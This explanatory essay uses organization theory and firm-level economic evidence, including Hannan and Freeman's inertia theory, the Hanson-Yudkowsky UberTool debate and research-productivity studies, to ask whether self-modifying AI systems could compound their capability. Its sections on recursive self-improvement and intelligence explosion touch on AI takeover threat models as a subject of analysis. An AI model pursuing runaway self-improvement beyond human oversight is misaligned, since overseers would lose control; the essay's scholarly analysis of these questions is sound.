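# What structural inertia in firms suggests about limits on recursive self-improvement

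## What do structural inertia and recursive self-improvement mean?

Structural inertia is an organization's tendency to reorganize more slowly than its environment changes. The term comes from organization theory, the study of how firms and other organizations form, work and shut down. Recursive self-improvement, a term from artificial intelligence (AI), is a repeated process in which a system's improvements to itself increase its ability to make further improvements.

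Firms can improve themselves, but they rarely seem to get far ahead of everyone else by doing so. The people who run a firm can study how it works, buy better tools, retrain staff and redraw departments. They can make the same changes to the departments whose job is improvement, such as the research laboratory or the planning office. A better research laboratory ought to be better at finding ways to run a research laboratory, so a firm that repeats the process often enough should gain a large lead. Firms employ clever people and have a financial incentive to do this, so the apparent rarity of such leads gives some reason to doubt that an AI system able to modify itself would gain one. How strong that reason is depends on what "structural inertia" and "recursive self-improvement" mean, and on several claims all being true.

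### Inertia compares two speeds

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave structural inertia its usual meaning in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). In their definition, an organization has high inertia when it can reorganize only much more slowly than the conditions around it change. The same firm can therefore be inert in one industry and nimble in another. A company that needs three years to redesign its main product has little inertia if customers' wants shift once in a generation, but a great deal if rivals bring out a new design every eighteen months.

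IBM shows that an inert firm can still change and profit from it. Its main business was large computers for companies and governments. Apple, Commodore and Tandy began selling ready-made personal computers in 1977, and IBM released its own in August 1981. IBM's model sold very well, and other manufacturers copied it for years. But IBM was still slow in the sense that matters here, because Apple had formed and started selling computers in less time than IBM took to follow.

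The claim about inertia also covers only part of an organization. A bank can change its payroll software in a few months, but it can't so easily become another kind of business. Hannan and Freeman identify four core features as the hardest to change: an organization's mission, its form of authority (who may give orders, and on what grounds), its main technology and its marketing strategy. In *Research*, an overview of that line of work, Hannan calls strong inertial pressure on core features a central premise of organizational ecology, the study of how populations of organizations change. He adds that the 1984 paper derived this premise from an evolutionary argument.

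### What makes self-improvement recursive

The idea behind recursive self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine clever enough to design machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it only for self-improvement that increases a system's ability to improve, rather than its performance at tasks.

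The difference is easy to lose, and a little notation helps. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. In each round the improver takes the current version of something, along with feedback on how that version did, and returns a new version:

next version = improver(current version, feedback)

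One pass through this line is a single improvement. Repeated passes with the same improver produce steady improvement by a fixed method. The process is recursive only when the improver also changes and the changed improver carries out the next round.

Suppose a routine rewrites an agent's instructions every night and adds one point to its test score each time. After a hundred nights the agent scores a hundred points higher, but the process isn't recursive, because the routine hasn't changed. It would start to become recursive if the agent's gains were used to improve the routine, so that later rewrites added more than a point or took less effort to find. Real systems with fixed routines can still be very productive. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems, have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms by repeatedly generating programs, scoring them and keeping the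 good ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes them as precursors to recursive self-improvement because their rules for proposing and selecting programs stay largely fixed.

Some researchers use the term more broadly. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any AI system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system in later work and later improvement. Most firms meet the same conditions whenever they reorganize a planning department and then let it plan, so under this broader definition there would be no puzzle about firms to explain.

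Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets a stricter test. A system must help to build its successor, and the successor must then need less work than its maker did for a comparable improvement, or make a bigger improvement on the same budget. This has to keep happening down a whole chain of systems. Each improvement is measured relative to the system that made it, since reaching a fixed level of performance can get easier without the next improvement getting any easier. If the first system needs a hundred steps to make an improvement of a given size, and every improvement takes at least one step, that number can fall at most ninety-nine times in a row. A longer chain has to meet the test in another way, for example by making bigger improvements on the same budget.

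Few experiments have tested this directly, but Liu and colleagues report two. In a trial of a system named MetaRSI-v1, both arms began from the same system and had matched budgets. The arm with an updated improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, against 4.9 for the arm without the update. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The update therefore produced a better improver in that one setting, not counting the resources the update used. The gain per round still shrank in both arms, so neither was close to an intelligence explosion. The other trial used AIDE², in which a fixed outer program had rewritten a research agent many times. When researchers compared the rewritten agent with the original outer program as improvers, three runs of each finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to separate. This suggests that a system can get much better at its job without getting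 noticeably better at making improvements.

### Weights, training and scaffold

Most current work on self-improving AI starts from large language models. These are neural networks, in effect very long calculations that take in text and predict how it continues. The numbers inside the calculation, often billions of them, are called weights, and they determine the model's behaviour. To train the model, a program repeatedly runs the network on example text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model.

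They are only numbers in a file, though, and there are other ways to edit them. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent works out new weight values for small language models to give them abilities they lacked. The paper reports that on an addition task, with a model of about 1.5 billion weights, all five official sessions reached a perfect score on practice problems, typically on the second pass. This isn't self-improvement, because the agent edited other models' weights and not its own.

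A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, which many authors call a "harness", is the code, prompts and tools around the model that let it work as an agent. For example, if the model's output requests a test, the scaffold runs the test and feeds back the result. *SIA* (2026) includes in the scaffold every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output: the standing instructions at the start of each request, the code that passes the model's requests to tools, and the code that extracts the final answer from its text. A scaffold can be edited like ordinary software, whereas changing a model's weights means altering a vast set of numbers, few of which anyone can interpret.

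### Four things that might improve themselves

The most modest candidate is a scaffold around a model with fixed weights, where the agent rewrites its own instructions, tools or control code. STOP, a program that improves code, does this by applying its improvement procedure to its own source. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes changes to the scaffold as typically fast, reversible and specific to a task. Their benefits may also be limited. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that if a scaffold can't change the weights, they limit what it can achieve, however ingenious it becomes.

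A model that changes its own weights is not subject to that particular bound. *Audit the Scaffold* uses the example of SEAL, whose developers trained a model to write its own material for fine-tuning, which is further training after a model's main training. The material the model writes therefore leads to a lasting change in its weights.

In much current work, a model helps to train its successor. The old model doesn't change but is replaced by a new one, so the improvement is in the line of models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the "self" in self-improvement as purely structural. It describes weak loops of this sort as already at work in the automatic tuning of training settings and in AI-assisted chip design. One generation can also improve the next through the data it produces. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, reached superhuman play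 at chess, shogi and Go by training repeatedly on the results of its own search, with its basic design unchanged. For language models, Sunehag notes, people and coding agents together made 7.38 billion commits (saved code changes) on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year before, and developers train later models on a selection of such code.

The largest candidate is a whole AI laboratory, with its researchers, agents, computers, and shared tests for judging new models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement can run through such an arrangement without any single AI rewriting itself. The inputs are hard to account for. Sunehag counts human effort and machine computation separately, because an agent that writes training code may cut the researchers' hours while total computation per improvement rises. If researchers' hours were the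 bottleneck, the laboratory speeds up, but faster progress doesn't show whether it has become more efficient at improving.

A laboratory is also a firm, or part of one, so evidence about firms bears on it directly. Using that evidence to draw conclusions about a scaffold of a few thousand lines of code depends almost entirely on an analogy between the code and a firm.

### The argument from firms

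Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Firms are capable systems that can modify themselves.
2. Firms seldom compound their capability, meaning that their gains seldom help to produce further gains round after round.
3. Identifiable mechanisms explain this.
4. Those mechanisms hold for any complex system that modifies itself.

The conclusion is that AI systems which modify themselves will seldom compound their capability either.

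The first premise is true only if firms are capable in a way that makes them worth comparing with advanced AI. Genewein and colleagues informally describe superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans. By that standard, a big firm would rank between any one person and superintelligence. Managers must also be able to change not only the firm's products but also how it improves itself, such as how it does research and picks managers.

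Testing the second premise requires a measure that separates improvement from growth, since a firm can double its sales by building a second factory identical to the first. Something like Sunehag's test would work: whether the next comparable improvement took the firm fewer resources than the last. The result also depends on whether we count the firm or the whole industry as the system. Methods leak and staff move to rivals, so an industry might compound its improvements while no single firm in it does. If the premise is right, we should almost never see a company like the one the economist Robin Hanson imagines, which uses its own tools to make better tools. Because this is a claim about frequency, a handful of striking firms would neither prove nor refute it.

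Organization theory offers three main mechanisms for the third premise. Coordination cost is the time and resources spent making the work of several people or agents fit together. Control loss is the share of a leader's intentions that is lost as orders and reports pass through others. Third, changing core features may raise a firm's hazard of failure, the rate at which organizations still operating at a given moment cease to exist. The premise requires these mechanisms to cause the lack of compounding, not merely accompany it. Inertia alone doesn't establish that, because a firm could keep pace with a slow market for a century, and so show no inertia, without ever getting better at reorganizing. Rival explanations also have to be ruled out; perhaps the market was full, or good ideas ran short. A shortage of good ideas might well apply to AI too (Genewein and colleagues list harder research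 among its possible bottlenecks), but for reasons unrelated to how firms work.

The fourth premise is the most demanding. The mechanisms would have to come from complexity and self-modification themselves, not from traits of people, who have careers and loyalties, get tired, and can't copy themselves before trying something risky. They would also have to be strong enough, since an effect can exist in every complex system and still be small compared with the gains. And because the premise covers *any* complex system, it has to hold for the scaffold, the self-editing model, the line of successors and the laboratory. If coordination problems constrain a laboratory of two thousand people but barely affect a program editing its own source, the argument holds for the laboratory but not for the program.

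## Do firms compound their own capability?

The second premise is that firms seldom compound their capability, and the easiest way to test it is to imagine a firm that does. In November 2008 Robin Hanson asked his blog's readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering an odd business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools unusually useful for improving one another. It will spend millions improving them, then use the better tools to improve the set again, selling only a few minor patents along the way. It plans to stay hidden until its costs are far below everyone else's, and then take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post and the long argument between them that followed.

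The loop in the plan does exist, since engineers use computers to design chips that go into better computers. Hanson accepted that a set of tools can improve very fast when the loop is short and each tool helps the next one a lot. But he thought such bursts usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have lasted long enough, and mattered enough, to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

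### The laboratory that came closest

Hanson's nearest real case to an UberTool was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his own team build better computer tools. He led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. It's hard to think of a better starting position, since Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century long before most people did. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

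This is an unclear test because Engelbart's team lost its funding and because he showed his inventions to the world, whereas UberTool would have hidden them. Hanson's more telling observation is that while the team had funding, its tools did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped the team much. A good tool needs a few big insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually come from a community of builders and users much larger than any laboratory's staff.

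Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of the world, but gave a different reason. In his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", he argued that the tools did not change the researchers' brains. Most of the work of writing or inventing happens in mental processes that people cannot observe in themselves, let alone edit. Cutting and pasting text is easier than using a typewriter, but coming up with good sentences and arguments takes as long as before. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labour of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be a gain of 2%.

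Yudkowsky had guessed in an earlier post that such tools gave a gain of about 10%, and Hanson had asked whether he really thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied in the essay that the relevant measure is the part of a gain that goes into making the next gain, not raw productivity. He compared office software to an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50% faster, but only once, because the faster version finds no optimizations that the slower one missed.

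His other point would hold even if the tools did improve the brains. A team of inventors gets nearly all its technology from outside, such as chips, electricity, published science and software. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its progress by just 0.5%, which is hard to notice. Yudkowsky also imagined a 50% gain that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Together these would make the team about 67% more productive, and the process would then stop. That would be an excellent result for a laboratory, but it would not make the team a threat to a world with a thousand times as many brains.

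Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrative, and he admitted to inferring a lot from a single paper by Engelbart. Still, his two points have different consequences for AI. His point about brains depends on the workers being human, since a firm can hire cleverer people but can't redesign the brains of those it has. His point about outside progress applies to anything small that depends on a large economy, including an AI. Yudkowsky made the same distinction, saying that if UberTool were itself a mind, and could take over more and more of the intellectual labour that outsiders perform, it "would be a different story".

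Low returns on research can also keep a firm from compounding its capability. Research that raises profits can pay for more research, but this loop speeds up only if each dollar of research brings in more than a dollar to spend on the next round. The software engineer Steve Newman tells a parable about a manufacturer that reinvests its profits this way until it makes everything on Earth, then shows why this doesn't happen. If a firm spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year and needs more than sixteen years to recover the $5 million.

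But Newman's result depends on the size of the firm. A manufacturer ten times as big could use the same $5 million process to save $3 million a year and recover the cost in twenty months. Growth can therefore make research more profitable, which is what a runaway firm would need. But the firm would also have to keep finding customers, and even Apple and Google are limited by the size of their markets.

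### Do the same firms keep pulling ahead?

Nobody routinely measures how good a firm is at improving itself, but economists do measure several things that compounding should affect, most obviously growth. If each gain made the next one easier, the firms that grew fastest in one period should often be among the fastest in the next.

Firms seldom sustain rapid growth. *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?* (Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2015) used 432,689 observations of Swedish firms between 1998 and 2008. Most of the fast-growing firms had just come out of three years of declining growth, and their chance of growing fast again was very low. Another Swedish comparison looked at the top 1% of firms by percentage growth in staff over three years. Only 1.49% of them made the top group again in the following period, compared with about 1% expected by chance, so past explosive growth was almost no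 help in predicting whether a firm would repeat it.

Evidence from Spanish manufacturers is similar. Esteve-Pérez, Pieri and Rodriguez (2019), in *One swallow does not make a summer*, followed a sample of these firms for about two decades. Roughly half had at least one spell of high growth, but a spell did not raise a firm's chance of another in the following year.

Two results point the other way. When firms in the Swedish comparison were ranked by the number of jobs they added instead of by percentage growth, 31.67% of the top group repeated. Large firms dominate such a ranking, so part of this is just big firms staying big, but the one-hit pattern still depends partly on how growth is measured. *Bursting into life* (Coad, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2018), which used data on every limited liability company in Sweden, found that sales growth does persist in new firms. A good period for a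 start-up tended to lead to another, but as firms aged, good periods soon tended to come before worse ones, so if young firms do compound, they stop early.

Growth is a rough measure of capability. A firm can grow by luck, and a firm that learns to do the same work with fewer people may shrink. These studies are therefore better evidence against runaway growth than against firms getting better at improving without growing.

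Survival is a useful second check because it doesn't require a firm to expand. A firm whose advantage over its rivals grew year after year should become less likely to die as it ages. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the risk of death depends on age, using more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped. The risk was roughly constant with age, except that it was lower in the first few years after listing. In every business sector, about half of any group of listed companies disappears within ten years, and about half of the remainder within the next ten.

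Calling these companies "dead" is often misleading, because mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of the exits, against 4.5% for bankruptcy and 3.5% for liquidation. Buyers often want a company because it is good at something, so a company may exit because it is capable. Daepp and colleagues separated mergers from other kinds of exit and found a roughly constant rate for each. We would also expect a constant rate if every firm improved at the same pace and none got ahead. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that firms build up a lead, but it is little help in judging whether they improve.

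In the same data, 160 companies reported sales in all sixty years, although the database missed many early failures, which makes the first decades look safer than they were. The longest-lived company that Daepp and colleagues mention, the Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, was founded in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. It had fourteen centuries to compound its capability and did not become globally dominant.

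### Improvements wear off

A firm can only build on improvements it keeps. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, in which researchers changed the management practices of randomly chosen weaving plants and left others as controls. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years later (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020) and found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. If the rate was steady, the plants lost about 7% of their remaining adopted practices each year.

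The other half of the new practices survived, and the treated plants were still well ahead of the controls. The experiment therefore shows a gain that lasted but did not keep growing. Better management is about the most general tool a firm can have, and a firm that compounded its capability would have used the new practices to find and install further ones. The firms said they lost practices because managers left and directors didn't have the time. Many practices spread between plants in the same firm, but few spread between firms, which counts against any claim that good methods always leak to competitors.

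*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) measured the same kind of loss on a production line. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the hours of direct labour each one took. At first the workers got better with practice, and by the 112th plane, in the fifth year, they needed about a sixth of the hours that the first had taken. Then the hours rose again, to a second peak at the 181st plane in March 1980.

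Benkard considered a strike, changes in the rate of production and several other explanations, and none of them fitted well. What did fit was forgetting. In his model, a factory's experience changes each month like this:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

At a monthly factor of 0.96, the factory keeps only 61% of its starting experience after twelve months. This loss can happen even if no individual worker forgets anything. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, so it laid people off and later had to train new ones. Its union contract also let senior workers move into better jobs as these opened up, and filling one opening could shift as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

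Under this equation, if the factory builds two planes every month, its experience rises only until it reaches fifty planes' worth, when the 4% it loses each month equals the two planes it gains. To go higher, it has to build faster, whereas without forgetting its experience would keep growing for as long as it ran. Benkard estimated that doubling experience cuts the hours per plane by 35–40%, so the learning is powerful, but it levels off at a constant rate of production.

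Experience also became less useful when the product changed. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, only about 70% of what workers knew about one version carried over to the other. Executives in the industry told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set productivity back because they disrupted workers' routines, so companies left their processes alone for as long as they could. Past improvement therefore gave firms in this industry a reason to avoid change. But the L-1011 is only one aircraft, built by hand in an unusually volatile market, and Benkard expected this kind of learning to matter less in industries such as chemicals, where engineers improve the process and not just the workers' skill.

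### Does the next improvement get cheaper?

Research departments come closest to doing what UberTool was supposed to do, because their job is to find improvements. Sunehag's test is whether the next comparable improvement takes fewer resources than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines nearly the same question for the American economy. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

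An industry could show that pattern even if research productivity held steady within each firm, for instance if the number of firms had risen. So in the 2017 version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues also studied individual listed US companies that reported research spending. They divided a firm's average growth over a decade by the number of researchers its budget could pay for. If a firm grows at 10% a year with 100 researchers and then at 5% with 200, its research productivity has fallen by a factor of four. Among the 1,712 firms they compared across two decades, the number of researchers doubled on average and research productivity, based on sales growth, fell by a factor of 3.9. It fell by a factor of 9.2 among the 469 firms they followed for three decades, and by a factor of 40.3 among the 149 they followed for four.

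Sales can rise or fall for many reasons besides new ideas, but research productivity also fell when measured using stock market value, number of employees or sales per employee instead. The fall averaged about 9% a year across all the samples, so the typical firm fails Sunehag's test badly.

A minority of firms passed: research productivity rose in 22.1% of those in the two-decade comparison and in 14.8% of those that could be followed for four decades. The roughly 22 firms whose productivity rose over four decades are the best candidates in this evidence for organizations that got better at improving over a long period, though some may simply have sold something that came into fashion. Even if all of them did get better at improving, they make up about one in seven of a group of long-lived survivors, which is compatible with "seldom".

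Other economists dispute this whole picture with good data. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort and colleagues, 2025) tracked the patents of every US firm over 46 years and found that patents per researcher rose, while the link between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable. Firms may file more patents for legal reasons without inventing more, but the paper also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that the return on research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. In their account, the benefits don't last as long as they used to because rivals make each innovation obsolete sooner.

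The premise as it stands hardly depends on who is right, because a firm doesn't pull away if its next improvement costs more, or if the improvement is cheap but a rival cancels it out within a few years. The difference matters a lot for AI. A shortage of good ideas may limit a machine too, whereas competition would not limit a system that had no close rivals.

### Organizations that already improve themselves

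Some people think the premise is false because the runaway has already happened. In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, Benthall (2012) argued that many organizations are already more intelligent than any human and are already working to become more intelligent. He counted an organization's computers as part of it, so its thinking power isn't limited to its members' brains. It can raise money, buy more computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research. Benthall also saw no reason not to call it recursive self-improvement when a firm reorganizes its own management.

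One reply was that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow. The commenter linked to a newspaper article on the physicist Geoffrey West, one of the researchers behind the survival study. His work suggests that cities become more productive per person as they grow, but companies don't. Another commenter pointed out that organizations rule the world anyway. The third reply, which seems to me the most useful, was that diminishing returns only mean that each additional unit of effort brings in less than the last, and growth can remain exponential if effort keeps rising. By some counts, scientific achievement per person has been falling since the 1890s, yet the period since has hardly been stagnant.

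One of Benthall's critics eventually accepted that organizations recursively improve themselves all the time, but said that none has ended up enormously far above where it began. Even that is debatable, since Google has come a long way from its beginnings and is still improving. His concession moves the dispute from whether the loop exists to how strong it is. The measurements show mostly weak loops. Half the new practices were gone in nine years, and more researchers are producing less growth.

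Katja Grace, who works on forecasting AI, has asked why corporations have had no runaway of their own. If some corporations are cleverer than individuals, and individuals can design corporations, then corporations ought to be able to design better ones, which could design better ones again. Consulting firms even study business methods for a living, and they have not taken off. There are several possible explanations:

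- Intelligence may not be general enough, so that being good at selling insurance doesn't make a company good at designing companies.
- Corporations may have no more general intelligence than a person has, however much more they get done.
- The real designer of corporations may be something larger than any of them, such as the market or the whole of a society's culture. A single corporation would then have to outdo its designer, not just match its founders.
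- Resources may run short before ideas do.

The third explanation fits the evidence best. It resembles Hanson's point about the thousands of small insights behind a good tool, and Yudkowsky's about the 1% of progress that a laboratory makes for itself. If it is right, firms will improve at about the pace of their surroundings, so their growth will rarely repeat and their death rate won't fall with age. The evidence doesn't rule out the other explanations, or more mundane ones. Staff and owners may take the gains before anyone reinvests them, and, as the writer Gwern Branwen has argued, a firm has no source code from which to copy itself exactly.

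### Firm, industry or economy

The premise is mostly right for single firms. They improve, sometimes by a great deal, but their gains tend to fade or be matched by rivals, and the next gain is usually harder to achieve. The evidence is indirect, because growth, survival and patents are stand-ins for the ability to improve. A minority of firms seem to have kept getting better at research for decades. Some investors have compounded money for as long. Yudkowsky's example was Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway has grown faster than the economy for many years. But Berkshire reinvests its profits, so its capital can grow even if its ability to improve does not.

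Whether an industry compounds its own capability depends on how strictly we define compounding. Chipmakers kept doubling the density of their chips for decades, and better chips helped them design the next ones and sell enough to pay for the work. Each gain helped produce the next, so this is compounding in a loose sense. But it fails Sunehag's test, because every doubling took more researchers than the last, and the industry kept going by drawing in more people and money from outside.

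The economy as a whole is the clearest exception to the premise. Its output pays for the education, equipment and research that raise later output, and it has grown exponentially over the last few centuries. Many of the things that hold a firm back don't hold back the economy. A firm can lose its lead when a method leaks or an engineer leaves, but the economy keeps both. The economy also contains its own suppliers, so an improvement in one place can reach the others. Engelbart's loop worked once it included the rest of the world. Almost everyone now uses a mouse, though Engelbart's laboratory got very little of the benefit.

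This weakens the argument from firms before we even consider its mechanisms. The economy compounds though it is at least as complex as a firm and modifies itself, so complexity and self-modification can't be enough to prevent compounding. The clearest difference between firms and the economy is how much of the progress they rely on comes from inside them. An AI agent that rewrites its own prompts but waits for an outside company to train its next model is in the same position as Engelbart's team. A laboratory whose AI systems did most of the research, wrote most of the software and designed the chips would be more like an economy, and the record of ordinary firms would be a much poorer guide to it.

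## Why would selection favour firms that resist change?

Firms rarely compound their capability, perhaps because the firms most willing to remake themselves tend not to last. Hannan and Freeman made this argument in their 1984 paper without assuming that managers are lazy or foolish. They argued that inertia is a by-product of the qualities that make an organization worth dealing with.

"Selection" here means that some firms fail while others survive, so the survivors' features become more common even if nobody chose or noticed them.

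### From reliability to inertia

The argument has three assumptions and a conclusion:

1. Selection favours organizations that are reliable and accountable.
2. An organization can be reliable and accountable only if it reproduces its structure from day to day.
3. Whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change.
4. Selection therefore favours organizations that are hard to change.

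A reliable organization consistently delivers similar quality on time. Customers, investors and staff may value this more than efficiency. A hospital, for example, would probably rather buy saline from a firm that always delivers on time than from a cheaper one that is sometimes late. An accountable organization can show how it used its resources, and which rules and decisions led to a particular result. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) note that demands for accountability are especially strong when a product or service carries serious risk. In their medical example, society wants licensed doctors to treat the sick by accepted procedures, and may care less about whether every patient fully recovers.

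The second assumption, that an organization has to keep reproducing its structure, is easy to overlook because organizations seem so solid. Staff go home every evening and some never return, yet the next morning the same offices have to handle the same forms and the same people have to answer to the same managers. If staff had to renegotiate all this daily, quality would vary and nobody could reconstruct how last month's decisions were made. According to Hannan and Freeman, standard routines keep a structure going, and so does institutionalization, which means that members come to take the organization's purposes and lines of authority for granted.

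Established routines and an accepted hierarchy also resist change. A nurse who has followed a procedure five thousand times can do it well without thinking, but will be slow and clumsy with a new one for a while. Staff who take the hierarchy for granted don't argue about it, but they may well start if someone proposes to replace it.

This third assumption is the weakest of the three, because a thing can be both easy to reproduce and easy to alter. A printer can run off ten thousand identical pages and then reset the type overnight. The assumption holds for firms to the extent that they reproduce themselves through habit and shared belief, which form and change slowly. It would fail for a firm with a well-practised routine for replacing its other routines.

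If the argument works, inertia can be a result of success rather than a defect. In Kelly and Amburgey's diagram of the theory, a reproducible structure raises inertia, inertia makes attempts to change the firm's core less common, and such attempts raise the chance of failure. An inert firm may therefore be well run, and its reluctance to change may be protecting it from failure.

But this kind of selection rewards survival rather than improvement. A market could fill up with dependable firms that have never improved the way they improve, even if no manager had decided against compounding improvements. The firms that tried to compound them would have failed more often or lost customers to less adventurous rivals.

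### Core, periphery, age and size

Hannan and Freeman used a university to show why the core is harder to change than the rest. Its teachers replace textbooks all the time, and hardly anyone objects. Replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extremely hard, because the curriculum expresses what the university is and determines which departments get money.

They ranked the four core features roughly by how strongly each is constrained, from stated goals at the top to marketing strategy at the bottom. Mission and authority come first for much the same reason as the curriculum does, since challenging either raises the question of what kind of organization this is. They put the organization chart in the periphery, outside the core, and thought managers could redraw it fairly freely because doing so provokes little moral or political opposition.

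The theory also predicts that older firms are harder to change and less likely to fail, because they have had longer to settle their routines and so should reproduce their structures more faithfully. A firm that reorganizes its core loses some of this advantage. It has to learn new roles and win back its customers' trust, which puts it in a position similar to that of a new firm.

The record of listed companies doesn't fit the prediction that the risk of failure falls with age. Their risk of disappearing was lowest in the first few years after listing and roughly constant after that. One possible reason for the constant risk is that firms become more dependable but less suited to current conditions as they age, and the two effects cancel out. Years since listing is also a poor measure of a company's age, because it may have been in business for decades before it sold shares.

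It's harder to define what it means for an old firm to change more slowly, because a firm can change often without changing much. Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos (2015), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, treat each possible design of an organization as a point in a space. A firm's speed of change is the distance between its old and new designs divided by the time the move took. Age-related inertia is a limit on that speed which tightens as the firm gets older. By this measure, a company that renames its divisions every spring would have a speed close to zero. The approach requires an agreed way to measure how far apart two designs are.

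Size should increase inertia too. While a firm is small, its founder can direct everyone personally, and the firm can change direction almost as quickly as the founder can change their mind. Past a certain size, the founder has to delegate, and the firm acquires a structure that no one person can simply overrule. Small firms should therefore attempt change more often than large ones. Hannan and Freeman also expected more of them to fail in the process, since a small firm has fewer resources to draw on while it reorganizes.

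The organization theorist James March argued in 1981 that organizations change continually, routinely and easily, although nobody can control those changes at will. This seems to contradict Hannan and Freeman's account, but they replied that they had defined inertia by relative speed. By that definition, a firm can change constantly and still be inert if it never changes fast enough to keep up with its environment.

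The second half of March's claim supports their argument. If change is common but hard to steer, much of it won't bring the firm closer to what its customers want, let alone make the firm better at changing. Changes compound only if they go in a chosen direction and build on one another.

March's objection does point to a risk in the idea of a core, though. If researchers call a feature peripheral whenever a firm changes it without trouble, no evidence could count against the theory. They need a way to tell how central a feature is before they see what happens when a firm changes it.

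### How one change forces others

Hannan eventually agreed that the list of four features was inadequate. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll called it ad hoc and pointed out that researchers had been describing all sorts of features as "core". They proposed judging a change by how many other changes it forces. By that standard, even the organization chart can be central, a possibility the 1984 paper had ruled out.

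They describe an organization as a set of units that follow rules. A unit sets some of its own rules, and other units impose the rest. Suppose a manufacturer's finance office starts to require costs by customer instead of by product. The sales department's invoices don't record what finance now needs, so sales has to redesign them. The new invoices may then require the warehouse to label its shipments differently. A cascade is a chain of changes like this, which one initial change forces on other units.

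General Motors reorganized after 1920, when it adopted Alfred Sloan's plan to give its divisions more independence under central coordination. Sloan wrote later that the actual division of responsibilities "could not be deduced by a process of logic" from the plan. The company had to work out new policies for products, coordination and finance as it went along.

Hannan and colleagues assume that the people dealing with each problem in a cascade take the change that began it as given and accept the first simple fix they find, even if a wider search would turn up a better one. Someone may think of cancelling the change, but by then restoring the old arrangement is often very hard. Forgotten rules can also prolong a cascade. Some rules apply only under certain conditions, and if those conditions haven't arisen for years, nobody remembers the rule until a new design triggers it.

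The mathematics is fairly simple. Let *p* be the probability that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit directly below it. A unit's centrality is the number of forced changes we should expect if that unit starts a cascade:

centrality = *p* × (one-step paths) + *p*² × (two-step paths) + *p*³ × (three-step paths) + …

A path is a route down the organization from the unit that makes the first change. Reaching a unit two steps away takes two forced changes in a row, which is why *p* is squared. The expected reorganization time is then:

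reorganization time = centrality × time per repair

Three small organizations show how this works. Each has units A, B and C, and A makes the first change. The figures are based on a *p* of 0.5 and three months for each repair.

| Structure | Centrality of A | Expected forced changes | Expected reorganization time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: A constrains B and C | 2*p* | 1.0 | 3 months |
| Chain: A constrains B, and B constrains C | *p* + *p*² | 0.75 | 2.25 months |
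| Chain with an extra link: A also constrains C directly | 2*p* + *p*² | 1.25 | 3.75 months |

In the star, B and C each have a 0.5 chance of having to change, so the average is one forced change. In the chain, C has to change only if A's change forces one in B and B's change then forces one in C. The chance of that is 0.25, so with B's 0.5 the average is 0.75. With the extra link, C may adapt to A and then have to adapt again to B. Hannan and colleagues count these as two changes, so the average rises to 1.25, two-thirds more than in the plain chain.

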